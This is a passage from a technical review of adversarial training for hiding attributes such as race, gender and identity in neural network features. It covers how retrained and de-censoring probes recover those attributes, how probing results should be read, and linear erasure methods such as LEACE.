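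To check whether the encoder failed to hide the attribute only in new tweets, Elazar and Goldberg trained attackers on 90% of the encoder's training tweets and tested them on the other 10%. The attackers scored between 58.1% and 64.3%, so the attribute was readable in the training tweets too. Race leaked somewhat more in 166,000 tweets new to the encoder, where the attacker scored 59.7%. Barrett and colleagues later re-examined the study and questioned how far such results carry over to new samples.

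### What a stronger adversary bought

Elazar and Goldberg then tried to strengthen the adversary by adding hidden units, increasing its weight λ, or using several adversaries at once. The table shows how far the attacker's accuracy was from 50%, in percentage points, after each change. The race column is for the mood network, and the other two are for the mention network.

| Adversary | Race | Gender | Age |
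|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.5 | 10.1 | 9.4 |
| Standard (300 units, λ = 1) | 6.0 | 8.5 | 7.3 |
| 500 to 8,000 units | 6.2–8.1 | 5.4–8.9 | 4.3–10.2 |
| λ from 0.5 to 3 | 6.8–10.2 | 4.9–7.8 | 4.8–8.5 |
| λ = 5 | main task failed | 6.5 | 3.2 |
| Two adversaries | 7.4 | 6.4 | 8.8 |
| Three adversaries | 6.5 | 4.9 | 6.7 |
| Five adversaries | 4.8 | 4.1 | 5.7 |

Larger adversaries never reduced the leakage of race. The largest adversary worked best for gender, and the 500-unit one worked best for age. With a 5,000-unit adversary, age leaked slightly more than with no adversary. These mixed results are not surprising, because the standard adversary already had enough capacity.

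Increasing λ did not reliably improve the results. Raising it to 3 increased the leak of race from 6.0 to 10.2 points, and at 5 the mood network did no better than chance. For age, a λ of 5 gave the smallest leak in the table, but accuracy on the main task fell from 74.7% without an adversary to 69.0%.

Using several adversaries helped most consistently when there were five. Each started from different random weights, and the encoder trained against the sum of their losses. The attribute could then stay hidden in some pattern only if all five adversaries failed to detect it. This lowered the attacker's accuracy on race to 54.8%. But the mood network performed no better than chance for the first five epochs, and with ten adversaries Elazar and Goldberg could not train it at all. Combining the three approaches did not improve on these results.

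Two attackers in these experiments scored below 50%, at 42.8% for gender and 43.7% for age. Elazar and Goldberg count these shortfalls as leaks of 7.2 and 6.3 points. The smallest leaks in the table probably understate the true leakage slightly, because they are the lowest of 14 settings compared on the same development tweets.

These data sets were balanced, but real ones seldom are. Elazar and Goldberg also built sets in which the attribute correlated with the task. In their example, men wrote 80% of the positive tweets and 20% of the negative ones. They still trained and tested the attacker on balanced tweets, because otherwise it could have predicted the attribute from a tweet's sentiment alone.

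On the unbalanced race data, the attacker predicted race with 73.5% accuracy without an adversary and 60.6% with the standard one. Changing the adversary's size or weight always made the leak worse. Using five adversaries lowered the attacker's accuracy to 58.6%, but accuracy on mood fell from 79.5% to 71.5%. If the race data had the same 80/20 split, Zhao and Gordon's bound implies that features independent of race allow at most 70% accuracy on mood. The network with five adversaries exceeded that limit, so some leak would have been unavoidable at its level of accuracy.

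### Where the leak was

Adversarial training left the race of some authors much easier to read from their tweets than the average accuracy of 56% suggests. Elazar and Goldberg repeated the standard mood experiment ten times with different random starting weights and trained an attacker on each encoder. At least nine of the ten attackers correctly predicted the author's race for 776 of the roughly 10,000 test tweets. The expected number would be only about 270 if all tweets were equally hard and the attackers, each 56% accurate, made independent mistakes.

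Many of these tweets contained spellings or phrasings typical of one group. Their words were also rarer in the training data than the words in tweets on which the attackers split evenly. Elazar and Goldberg suggest that rare words appeared too few times in training for the adversary's gradient to change how the network represented them.

To find out which part of the encoder was responsible for the leak, they took an ordinary network and one trained against five adversaries, and swapped their word vectors and the LSTMs that read them. The attacker scored 59.3% when the adversarially trained LSTM read the ordinary word vectors. It scored 67.8% when the ordinary LSTM read the adversarially trained word vectors, more than the 64.5% it scored on the ordinary network. Most of the leak therefore came through the LSTM, although the swapped parts had not trained together and may behave differently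 than in their original networks.

### Faces, scenes and authors

Song and Shmatikov call it overlearning when a network learns to recognise attributes that its task does not require. They tested whether adversarial training prevents it on seven data sets, including:

- **UTKFace**, 23,000 photographs of faces. The task was gender and the attribute was race.
- **FaceScrub**, 74,000 photographs of 500 people. The task was gender and the attribute was the person's identity.
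- **Places365**, 73,000 photographs of places. The task was to tell indoor from outdoor scenes, and the attribute was which of 365 kinds of scene the photograph showed.
- **Twitter**, 46,000 tweets by 151 users. The task was the user's age and the attribute was who wrote the tweet.

The adversary had two hidden layers of 256 and 128 units. After adversarial training, Song and Shmatikov trained a new probe of the same design for 50 epochs on a separate labelled set half the size of the network's training set.

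On UTKFace and Places365, suppression lowered main-task accuracy by less than one percentage point. The retrained probe's accuracy fell from 62.2% to 53.3% for race on UTKFace and from 31.0% to 12.6% for scene type on Places365. On FaceScrub, main-task accuracy fell by 0.9 points, but the probe still identified the person 30.2% of the time, compared with 33.7% without an adversary. The trade-off was worst on Twitter, where accuracy on the main task, predicting age, fell from 76.2% to 58.0% (guessing scores 45.2%), while the probe's accuracy at identifying authors fell only from 38.5% to 34.3%.

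Song and Shmatikov report that random guessing scores 1.37% on Places365. A single guess among 365 equally common scenes would be right 0.27% of the time, and 1.37% is five in 365, so their Places365 scores probably count an answer as correct if the right scene is among the probe's top five.

The results on the other data sets also varied. In the medical records of 55,000 patients, used to train a network to estimate the risk of death, the probe for age scored 32.5% without an adversary and 32.0% with one. On family and holiday photographs, the score of the probe for whether two people appeared in the same picture fell from 88.0% to 70.0%, close to the 68.5% expected from guessing. But the network's accuracy at recognising people, its main task, also fell, from 77.3% to 52.0%.

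An encoder's final layer can reveal a person's gender and little more about their identity, although adversarial training did not produce such an encoder. If the encoder output only its answer to the gender question, a single bit, the decoder would predict gender just as accurately. A probe for identity could do no better than name the most common man or the most common woman in the data, so its accuracy on FaceScrub would be at most twice the guessing rate of 1.42%. Song and Shmatikov's conclusion that overlearning may be intrinsic to some tasks, and that there may be no features that reveal a person's gender but not their race or identity, is therefore too strong for the final layer.

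Another method that Song and Shmatikov tested came closer. It adds random noise to the features and penalises any information they retain about the input in general, as well as about the attribute, without using an adversary. On Places365 it reduced the probe's accuracy to 2.3%, with 89.8% accuracy on the main task. On FaceScrub the figures were 10.6% and 97.7%. But on UTKFace it leaked as much as adversarial training did and lowered main-task accuracy more, and on the holiday photographs it did worse on both measures.

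Increasing the weight on suppression did not stop the leak either. On FaceScrub and Twitter, it hurt performance on the main task and reduced the leak slightly or not at all. On UTKFace and Yelp, a set of restaurant and shop reviews, it made the attribute easier to predict. Song and Shmatikov suggest that the adversary may have dominated the rest of the optimisation.

Adversarial training also needs data in which the attribute to be hidden varies. Song and Shmatikov trained four gender classifiers, each on faces of a single race, and then ran faces of four races through them. A probe predicted race from the resulting features with 60.8% to 62.0% accuracy, compared with 62.2% for a classifier trained on all four races. No adversary could have prevented this, because it would have had nothing to predict when all the training faces were of the same race.

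Suppression at one layer also does not protect the layers before it. With full-strength suppression at the last hidden layer of the FaceScrub network, accuracy on gender fell by only 0.9 points. But Song and Shmatikov could still keep the network up to any of its five layers, add a new classifier and fine-tune the resulting model on a small data set to recognise people. This model was 1.6 to 5.6 points more accurate than one trained from scratch on the same data. Suppression at the first layer prevented such reuse but lowered accuracy on gender by 45 points.

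### Why a weaker probe finds less

In the earlier study, *Controllable Invariance through Adversarial Feature Learning* (2017), Xie and colleagues recovered much less than Song and Shmatikov did. They trained their encoder against a neural network but tested it with a logistic regression.

A network with hidden layers can closely approximate any linear classifier, so if no such network can predict the attribute from an encoder's output, logistic regression can't either. Logistic regression should therefore fail if adversarial training worked, but it may also fail when the training didn't work, as with the features (K, S xor K).

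Song and Shmatikov's explanation for the gap is plausible, but their tables do not include a logistic regression trained on their own suppressed features. That comparison would have shown how much of the gap comes from the probe and how much from other differences between the studies.

### De-censoring

Even a probe of the adversary's own design missed part of what was there. Song and Shmatikov's de-censoring attack assumes an attacker who has some labelled inputs and can run them through the frozen encoder. The attacker does the following:

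1. Train a separate network on the labelled inputs to predict the attribute, with no suppression, and record the hidden features it computes for each input.
2. Run the same inputs through the frozen encoder.
3. Train a one-layer map T that turns the encoder's features z into an approximation of the separate network's features, by minimising the squared distance between them.
4. Train a probe on T(z) in place of z.

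The map adds no information about the attribute, but it does some of the decoding that the probe would otherwise have to do.

The same probe could in principle learn this from labels if it had one more layer. But a label identifies only the person in the photograph, while the target in step 3 gives the value of every feature that a network good at recognising people would compute, so it provides much more guidance per example. Song and Shmatikov's tables do not include results for a deeper probe trained only on labels, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the guidance and how much from the extra layer.

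De-censoring raised accuracy from 53.3% to 59.4% on UTKFace, from 12.6% to 19.7% on Places365, from 34.3% to 36.6% on Twitter, and from 30.2% to 40.4% on FaceScrub. Song and Shmatikov report the FaceScrub gain as 12.24 points, but the accuracies in their tables, 30.23% and 40.37%, differ by 10.14 points, so at least one of the three numbers must be wrong.

On UTKFace, adversarial training seemed to remove 45% of the probe's accuracy above guessing. After de-censoring, the reduction was only 14%, so most of the apparent loss came from features that had become harder to read. The true reduction in readable information may be larger than 14%, because Song and Shmatikov did not report de-censoring results for the ordinary network, where the attack might also have raised accuracy.

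The FaceScrub result supports the same conclusion. If the 40.4% figure is right, the attack scored higher on the suppressed features than the plain probe did on ordinary ones (33.7%). The two scores come from different attacks on different networks, and 33.7% was only the score of one kind of probe, so the higher figure does not mean that suppression added information.

### Gene activity in mice

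In a more recent test, reported in *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (March 2026), Paul, Ferrari and colleagues trained a network on public data to estimate a mouse's age from its gene activity. They tried to hide the mouse's sex, the tissue, the sequencing platform and the source study so that the network would work on data from new studies.

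During training, the adversary received five updates to detect the four attributes for every two updates the encoder received to hide them. The adversary's loss rose and then levelled off, as it would if suppression were working.

The logistic regression they trained afterwards still predicted the attributes better than the same probe trained on shuffled labels. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracies for each label to keep a common label from dominating the score. Balanced accuracy mostly fell, though not steadily, as they raised the suppression weight towards 50, but the attributes remained recoverable.

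They say some recovery may be unavoidable because the attributes can correlate with age. If one laboratory studied mostly old mice and another mostly young ones, features that predict age would also help identify the laboratory. A comparison with shuffled labels does not account for this correlation. A probe given only the animals' ages would show how much of the recovery the correlation explains.

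### Sensors, voices and photographs

Gradient reversal is also still used for speech. *Universal Semantic Disentangled Privacy-preserving Speech Representation Learning* (2025), for example, uses it to remove the speaker's identity from features that should carry only what the person said.

*PASS* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested six adversarial methods on voices, photographs and motion recordings from phones. These methods alter the data itself instead of producing an internal representation, so an altered recording can replace the original in existing software. The training objective is otherwise similar. One network alters the data, and a classifier is trained to predict the private attribute from the result. Chen and colleagues then trained a new classifier on the altered data.

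For the motion recordings, they report that the adversarial classifiers identified gender correctly between 56.9% and 64.5% of the time, and the retrained ones between 79.9% and 83.9%. Always answering with the more common gender would be right 57.0% of the time. The methods were also meant to hide which of 24 people was moving. The adversarial classifiers identified the person at most 11.7% of the time, and the retrained ones between 31.9% and 48.4%. Guessing would be right 5.3% of the time.

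The voices came from 60 people reading digits aloud. After five of the six methods, a retrained classifier predicted the speaker's gender with 93.6% to 97.5% accuracy, compared with 99.7% on the original data and 80.0% for guessing. The sixth method reduced this to 82.6%, but it also reduced accuracy at recognising the digit from 99.9% to 29.0%. On photographs of celebrities, three methods barely reduced accuracy at predicting gender, from 98.9% to 98.7% or 98.8%.

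Chen and colleagues tested these methods for comparison with their own, and better tuning might have reduced the leaks. They attribute the leaks to the same bound that Pimentel and colleagues derived, which is only a lower bound on the mutual information. Their own method replaces each recording with a different one, chosen at random with learned probabilities. On the motion data, a retrained classifier then did no better than guessing at the person's gender, while accuracy in identifying the type of activity was 96.8%.

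Strong retrained probes have also recovered information after other kinds of suppression. *FairSplit* (2026) divides a network's features into two parts, one meant to hold a sensitive attribute and the other to be free of it. On frozen features from CLIP, a widely used image model, a linear probe scored only 50% to 64% on the supposedly free part, where guessing would score 50%, but a network with two hidden layers recovered the attribute in every setting. *Association Restoration Test* (2026) examined image classifiers after training meant to make them unlearn a misleading cue, and found that the cue could be read from their features nearly as well as before.

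### The scores side by side

The table below compares the adversarial studies that print their scores. The last column gives the retrained probe's accuracy above guessing as a fraction of the accuracy above guessing without suppression. For Chen and colleagues, the scores without suppression come from classifiers trained directly on the original data, and the ranges cover all six methods.

Every retrained probe in the table scored above chance, but most scored clearly lower than they would have without suppression. The probe recovered completely on Fuchs and colleagues' block towers, and nearly did on the celebrity photographs. The shares apply only to the probes used. For example, de-censoring raised the share for race in UTKFace from 55% to 86%.

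| Study and attribute | Adversarial probe | Retrained probe | Without an adversary | Guessing | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elazar and Goldberg: race, mood network | 49.0% | 56.0% | 64.5% | 50% | 41% |
| Same study: race, mention network | 3.9 points from 50% | 63.1% | 71.5% | 50% | 61% |
| Same study: gender | about 50% | 58.5% | 60.1% | 50% | 84% |
| Same study: age group | about 50% | 57.3% | 59.4% | 50% | 78% |
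| Song and Shmatikov: race, UTKFace | not given | 53.3% | 62.2% | 42.5% | 55% |
| Same study: identity, FaceScrub | not given | 30.2% | 33.7% | 1.4% | 89% |
| Same study: kind of scene, Places365 | not given | 12.6% | 31.0% | 1.4% | 38% |
| Same study: author, Twitter | not given | 34.3% | 38.5% | 6.9% | 87% |
| Chen and colleagues: gender, motion | 56.9–64.5% | 79.9–83.9% | 98.0% | 57.0% | 56–66% |
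| Same study: identity, motion | 4.7–11.7% | 31.9–48.4% | 91.7% | 5.3% | 31–50% |
| Same study: gender, voices | not given | 82.6–97.5% | 99.7% | 80.0% | 13–89% |
| Same study: gender, photographs | not given | 92.2–98.8% | 98.9% | 59.4% | 83–100% |

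## What a retrained probe's result does not show

A retrained probe's score measures how well one kind of probe predicts the attribute from one set of frozen features. A high score alone does not show that the encoder has a general representation of gender or age, or that the network relies on it. Nor is a low score enough to show that information about the attribute is gone.

### A leak confined to one collection of tweets

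A probe that predicts gender from the features of tweets may have found a pattern that holds only in that collection. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, 2019) tested whether this was true of the age and gender leaks that Elazar and Goldberg had reported. (Elazar co-wrote both papers.) Some correlations hold almost everywhere. For example, a phrase like "as a mother" indicates gender in most texts. Others hold only within one domain, and some are accidents of a finite sample.

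Barrett and colleagues set aside 10,000 tweets by authors who did not appear in the training data and trained the networks and probes again. They then applied these probes to other collections without retraining them. The table shows the probes' accuracy, where guessing scores 50%. An asterisk marks scores they report as significantly different from guessing.

| Test data | Age, no adversary | Age, adversary | Gender, no adversary | Gender, adversary |
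|---|---|---|---|---|
| New authors, same collection | 67.86%* | 53.45%* | 56.79%* | 53.74%* |
| Tweets by 100 other authors | – | – | 50.92% | 52.57% |
| Tweets labelled by crowd workers | – | – | 51.63%* | 50.74%* |
| Blogs | 50.63%* | 55.12%* | 50.85% | 49.95% |
| Hotel reviews | 51.03% | 50.26% | 50.44% | 49.28% |
| Other social media | 50.32% | 50.16% | 50.34% | 48.34% |

After adversarial training, the probes still beat guessing on new authors from the same collection, but they scored close to 50% on most other data. The clearest exception was age in blogs, where the probe did better than on the tweets and better than the probe for the network without an adversary. For gender, the two exceptions were the crowd-labelled tweets, at 50.74%, and the 100 other authors, at 52.57%.

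The asterisks are a poor guide to these exceptions. If the 49,600 tweets by the 100 other authors were independent, 52.57% would be 11 standard deviations above guessing. The 50.74% on 6,400 crowd-labelled tweets would be only 1.2 above, yet it has an asterisk. But tweets by the same person are not independent, which also makes the main test less certain. The original collection has about 390 tweets per person, so 10,000 tweets may come from fewer than 30 people. The 67.86% for age is higher than the 64.8% that Elazar and Goldberg reached by training a network directly on age, which suggests that the result depends heavily on who is in the test set.

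Barrett and colleagues conclude that the leaks would not bias the network's decisions on new data. Their test does not quite establish this, because a probe trained on tweets can fail on blogs even if the features of blogs reveal the author's age. For example, older people might write longer tweets than younger people but shorter blog posts. Testing whether the features of blogs reveal age would require retraining the probe on blogs.

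They did not repeat the test for race, which Elazar and Goldberg's probe had predicted even better on 166,000 new tweets. They also call their results "orthogonal" to the earlier paper's main claim, that adversarial training does not always remove bias. The leaks from networks trained without an adversary transferred just as badly, so the result is mostly about how to test for a leak. Claiming that an encoder represents gender in general requires testing the probe on other collections, but an attacker interested in one collection can exploit patterns that exist only there.

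### Attributes that correlate with the task

A probe can also succeed because the attribute correlates with the main task's label. In Elazar and Goldberg's unbalanced example, where men wrote 80% of the positive tweets and 20% of the negative ones, features that encoded only a tweet's mood would let a probe predict gender with 80% accuracy. Those features would contain 0.28 bits of information about gender, but only because they encode the mood.

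On balanced data, a probe using the same features can score only 50%. Both the training and test data need to be balanced, because a probe trained on the unbalanced tweets would learn to rely on mood, and on a balanced test set it might then miss a weaker signal that comes from gender. For privacy, though, the unbalanced score is also relevant, because an attacker can use the correlation between mood and gender.

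Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, saw this effect in a network that judges whether one sentence contradicts another. The attribute was whether the sentence contained a negation word such as "never". They varied κ, the share of examples in which the task label and the attribute agree. After adversarial training, the probe's accuracy fell to a level that depended on κ rather than to 50%. A probe can reach an accuracy of κ using features that contain only the task label, so successful removal would produce such a score, but a network that kept some of the attribute could produce it too.

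### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check on how much of a probe's success comes from memorising. Their probes predicted the part of speech of each word from the features of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

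A linear probe was right on 97.2% of the real tags and 71.2% of the random ones. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores selectivity, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and only 4.5 for the larger one. Reducing the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 points and barely affected accuracy on the real tags. Dropout, the most popular way to restrain probes, did not reliably raise selectivity.

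To apply the idea to tweets, an experimenter could give each author a random label and test whether a probe trained on some of each author's tweets can predict the label from the others. If it can, a high score for gender on the same authors may only mean that the probe identifies individual authors.

Pimentel and colleagues criticise control tasks, arguing that the best model for one is a pure memoriser, whereas real tagging depends on context, since "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74.48% on a control task. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, it would be the least selective of the probes compared, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

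A control can also randomise the labels while keeping a known correlation. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which hidden states from a language model's reasoning would work when patched into another run. States from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control shuffled the labels among states at the same position, and all 50 of the paper's main probes beat it.

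The same method would work for adversarial training. Shuffling the attribute labels among examples with the same task label preserves their correlation with the task but removes every other link to the features. With the mood-only features above, probes trained on the real and the shuffled labels would both score 80%. A higher score on the real labels would mean that the features reveal more about gender than mood does.

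### Why a probe may fail

*Provably Fair Representations* (2017) criticises earlier work for relying on one particular learner's failure to exploit the cleaned data. A learner can fail because its design is too weak, its training went badly, or it had too few examples.

A retrained probe can miss an attribute that a feature fully determines because the probe can't represent the pattern, training doesn't find it, or there is too little data. All three can happen with a single feature. Let z be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let the attribute be 1 if the first two decimals of z form an odd number and 0 if they form an even one, so 0.37 always means 1 and 0.38 always means 0. No linear classifier can be right more than 51% of the time, because the labels alternate across 100 equal intervals. A network with about 100 hidden units could represent the pattern, but gradient descent tends to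 learn slowly varying patterns first and may stay near chance for a long time. A probe that copies the label of the nearest training example reaches about 62% accuracy with 100 examples and 99.5% with 10,000.

An encoder is unlikely to learn exactly this code, but the example shows why it is worth adding other kinds of probe besides larger networks. A nearest-neighbour classifier or an ensemble of decision trees may find information that a network misses. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) warns that users of a representation may have more powerful models than those used to hide the attribute. With many probes, the experimenter should choose the best one on validation data and score it on separate test data, because the highest of many scores is partly luck.

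### Description length

Even several probes give an incomplete picture if we measure only their final accuracy. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov) proposes a measure that also reflects how hard the attribute is to learn. It counts the bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the features.

In their online code, Alice sends the first t₁ labels without compression, at log₂ K bits each if there are K possible labels. Both then train the same probe on those labels. Alice uses its predictions to compress the next block, both retrain on everything sent so far, and so on. A label to which the probe gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits. The total is

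L = t₁·log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(label | features, earlier labels)

where the sum covers all the labels after the first block.

Suppose there are 10,000 binary labels with both values equally likely, so sending them uncompressed takes 10,000 bits. With one encoder, a probe trained on 100 labels compresses the rest to half a bit each, for a total of 100 + 9,900 × 0.5 = 5,050 bits. With another encoder, the probe can only guess until it has seen 5,000 labels and then compresses the rest equally well, for a total of 7,500 bits. Both probes end up with the same cross-entropy, but an attacker needs 50 times as many labels for the second encoder.

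Voita and Titov also use a variational code, in which Alice sends the probe's weights explicitly, so a more complicated probe takes more bits to send. The two codes gave similar results. On ELMo's lowest layer, a probe scored 93.7% on real part-of-speech tags and 96.3% on Hewitt and Liang's random ones, so accuracy alone would suggest that the layer represents the random tags better. The online code took 173 kilobits for the real tags and 302 for the random ones. Across ten probe designs, accuracy ranked the two tasks wrongly in eight, and description length ranked them correctly in all ten.

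Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues used the online code to evaluate their adversarially trained features. The code is good for detecting when suppression has made an attribute slower to learn. But a long code is still not evidence of removal, because the average number of bits saved per label is only another lower bound on I(Z;S). For the features (K, S xor K), a logistic probe would need a full bit for every label no matter how many it had seen, so trying several probe families is still important.

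### Readable but unused

A probe can recover an attribute that the network does not use. Suppose an encoder outputs the task label as z₁ and the attribute as z₂, and the decoder returns the sign of z₁. A probe can read the attribute perfectly from z₂, but changing z₂ never changes the decoder's output. Something similar may have happened in Fuchs and colleagues' block-tower experiments, where accuracy on hard towers improved even though a probe fully recovered the misleading cue.

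To find out what a network uses, an experimenter has to change the features and watch the output. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with the language model BERT. They trained a linear classifier to predict a property of each word, removed the directions it relied on from BERT's representation, and repeated this until linear classifiers could do no better than always guessing the most common label. They then had BERT predict the word from what was left. For comparison, they removed the same number of random directions. The table shows the results for BERT's last layer when the word itself was visible in the input. With no directions removed, BERT predicted 94% of the words correctly.

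| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Words correct after removal | Words correct after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% | 13.2% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
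| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe can easily read phrase boundaries from the last layer, but removing them did not hurt word prediction at all. Across the six properties, higher probe accuracy was not associated with more damage from removal, although six properties are too few to detect anything weaker than a very strong relationship.

The answer also depends on the input and the layer. When the word was masked and BERT had to infer it from context, removing information about where phrases end lowered its accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, while removing random directions lowered it by 0.4. BERT may also use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer need them in the last.

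### When removal damages something else

Kumar and colleagues argue that amnesic probing can make a model appear to use an attribute it does not use, because the classifier that guides the removal may rely on features of the main task. They prove that this can happen even when the attribute's features are enough to predict it perfectly. In an example with only four people, z₁ indicates profession, z₂ indicates gender, and the decoder predicts profession from the sign of z₁ alone.

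| Gender | Profession | Features (z₁, z₂) | After removing the probe's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| − | − | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| + | − | (−1, 3) | (−2, 2) |
| − | + | (1, −3) | (2, −2) |

If a probe predicts gender from z₁ + z₂, all four people are 1.41 units from its boundary, which is the largest margin possible. A probe could also use z₂ alone, but the nearest people would then be only 1 unit away. Logistic regression approaches the z₁ + z₂ solution if it is trained for long enough. Removing the direction z₁ + z₂ leaves the first two people with identical features, so the decoder can only guess their professions. Its accuracy falls from 100% to 75% on average, and an experimenter would wrongly conclude that the decoder had used gender.

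In a second check, Elazar and colleagues add the true property back to the features and retrain the layer that makes the prediction. This example would pass that check, because a retrained decoder could predict the missing professions from gender. Balancing the labels would not help either, since profession and gender already agree in exactly half the cases.

Kumar and colleagues applied the same repeated removal to classifiers they had trained not to use the attribute. Whenever the task and the attribute were correlated, the classifier that detects contradictions fell to chance accuracy. Stopping the removal early was no safer, since in one synthetic test a classifier that had not used the attribute became sensitive to it partway through, and its predicted probabilities shifted by about 25 percentage points when the attribute changed. Adversarial training also made a classifier start using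 an attribute it had not used before. Their theorems assume a frozen encoder with separate task and attribute features, but their experiments do not.

The size of the problem depends on the removal method. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the BERT experiment in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. Removing grammatical relations cut word accuracy from 94.1% to 8.7%, but removing as many random directions cut it to 4.7%. They also tried mean projection, which removes only one direction per label, based on the difference between that label's average features and the average of the rest. This lowered accuracy to 79.5%, while removing random directions left it at 94.0%. So BERT probably does use grammatical relations, but removing them lowers accuracy by about 15 points, not 85.

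In the four-person example, mean projection would remove exactly z₂ without harming the decoder, because the two genders have the same average z₁. If gender and profession were correlated, the two genders' averages would differ in z₁ too, and the projection would again hurt performance on the task.

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, reply that the worst faults occur when researchers delete a property, and that changing its value works better. They altered BERT's features so that a singular subject looked plural or the reverse, using the same classifiers that guide the repeated removal. Separately trained probes then predicted the new value with full confidence, and BERT's accuracy at choosing the verb form fell from 98.6% to almost zero. This is strong evidence that BERT uses those features. The probes' predictions alone would be weaker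 evidence, because the probes were fixed and an intervention can mislead a fixed probe by shifting the features. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies similar measures to Llama-3-8B, a larger language model.

### What fairness and privacy require

To be fair, a known decoder's predictions only need to be independent of the attribute, so the features may still contain the attribute in readable form. But a decoder that never uses the attribute's feature can still be unfair by this standard. If the task label agrees with the attribute for 90% of each group, a decoder that reads only z₁ gives a positive answer to 90% of one group and 10% of the other. Kumar and colleagues therefore recommend enforcing fairness on the predictions, not the representation.

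Designers who share features cannot check every decoder that others might build on them. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (2021) proves that no representation, except one that is the same for everyone, can guarantee equal rates of positive predictions across groups for every classifier built on it and every population. Features that are independent of gender among one company's applicants may reveal it among another's, so the designer has to test them again on each new population.

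Privacy requires that the protected information be unreadable from the features themselves, whatever the decoder does with them. Zero mutual information may be unattainable, so anyone claiming privacy has to state which probes the claim covers and how many labelled examples those probes can train on.

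## Erasure methods with a guarantee

Some erasure methods provably prevent linear probes from reading an attribute. They apply a fixed map to the trained encoder's features and leave the encoder itself unchanged. The most direct of these methods uses no adversary, so its guarantee does not depend on whether adversarial training has converged. More recent methods try to extend the protection to nonlinear probes, but their guarantees are weaker.

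### Removing one classifier's direction at a time

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection, the repeated removal method used in the amnesic probing experiments on BERT. Each round trains a new linear classifier and projects the features onto its nullspace, the directions that don't affect its score. With two labels, each round removes one dimension. Multiplying the projections gives a single matrix that can be applied to new features.

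One projection is often not enough, because several directions can each partly predict the attribute. For example, suppose the attribute s and another property n that the main task needs are independent, and each is equally likely to be +1 or −1. Suppose also that the encoder outputs z₁ = s + n and z₂ = n. The last column shows LEACE, a method explained below.

| s | n | Features (z₁, z₂) | After one round | After two rounds | After LEACE |
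|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | (2, 1) | (1.5, 1.5) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| +1 | −1 | (0, −1) | (−0.5, −0.5) | (0, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| −1 | +1 | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| −1 | −1 | (−2, −1) | (−1.5, −1.5) | (0, 0) | (−1, −1) |

Since z₁ − z₂ equals s, a logistic regression trained for long enough relies on that difference. Removing that direction leaves the two groups with different averages, and a linear threshold still predicts s correctly in three of the four cases. A second round removes the only remaining direction, which destroys n along with s.

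### Equal averages and LEACE

The first round failed because it removed the direction the classifier used, (1, −1), instead of the direction in which the group averages differ, (1, 0). *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proved that no linear probe can beat a constant guess under any convex loss, such as cross-entropy or squared error, if and only if every label has the same average features.

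One half of the proof uses Jensen's inequality. For any linear probe with output b + Wz on features z, the average loss over examples with the same label is at least the loss at their average output, which is b plus W times their average features. If every label group has the same average features m, this average output is b + Wm for every group. Always guessing b + Wm therefore does at least as well as the probe.

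For the other half, suppose a logistic probe can do no better than a constant guess. With labels 0 and 1, the best constant guess for the probability that s = 1 is its overall frequency p. Zero weights are then optimal, so the derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to the weights must be zero there. That derivative is the average of (p − s)·z, so p·E[Z] equals p·E[Z|S=1]. The group with s = 1 therefore has the same average z as the whole population, and so does the group with s = 0. Belrose and colleagues prove this for any number of labels.

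Equal averages also mean that every feature has zero covariance with the label, which many affine maps can achieve. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the one that changes the features least, measured by mean squared distance:

r(z) = z − W⁺PW(z − μ)

Here μ is the average feature vector, and W is the whitening map, which rescales the features so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance. P projects onto the whitened directions that covary with the label, and W⁺ undoes the whitening. For two labels and an invertible covariance matrix Σ, the formula reduces to

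r(z) = z − c·[cᵀΣ⁻¹(z − μ)] / (cᵀΣ⁻¹c)

where c lists each feature's covariance with s.

In the example, z₁ has variance 2, z₂ has variance 1, their covariance is 1, and c = (1, 0). This gives cᵀΣ⁻¹ = (1, −1) and cᵀΣ⁻¹c = 1, so LEACE subtracts z₁ − z₂, which equals s, from the first feature. This leaves both groups with the same two points and preserves n. Mean projection, which sets z₁ to zero, also equalises the averages, but its mean squared change is 2 instead of 1.

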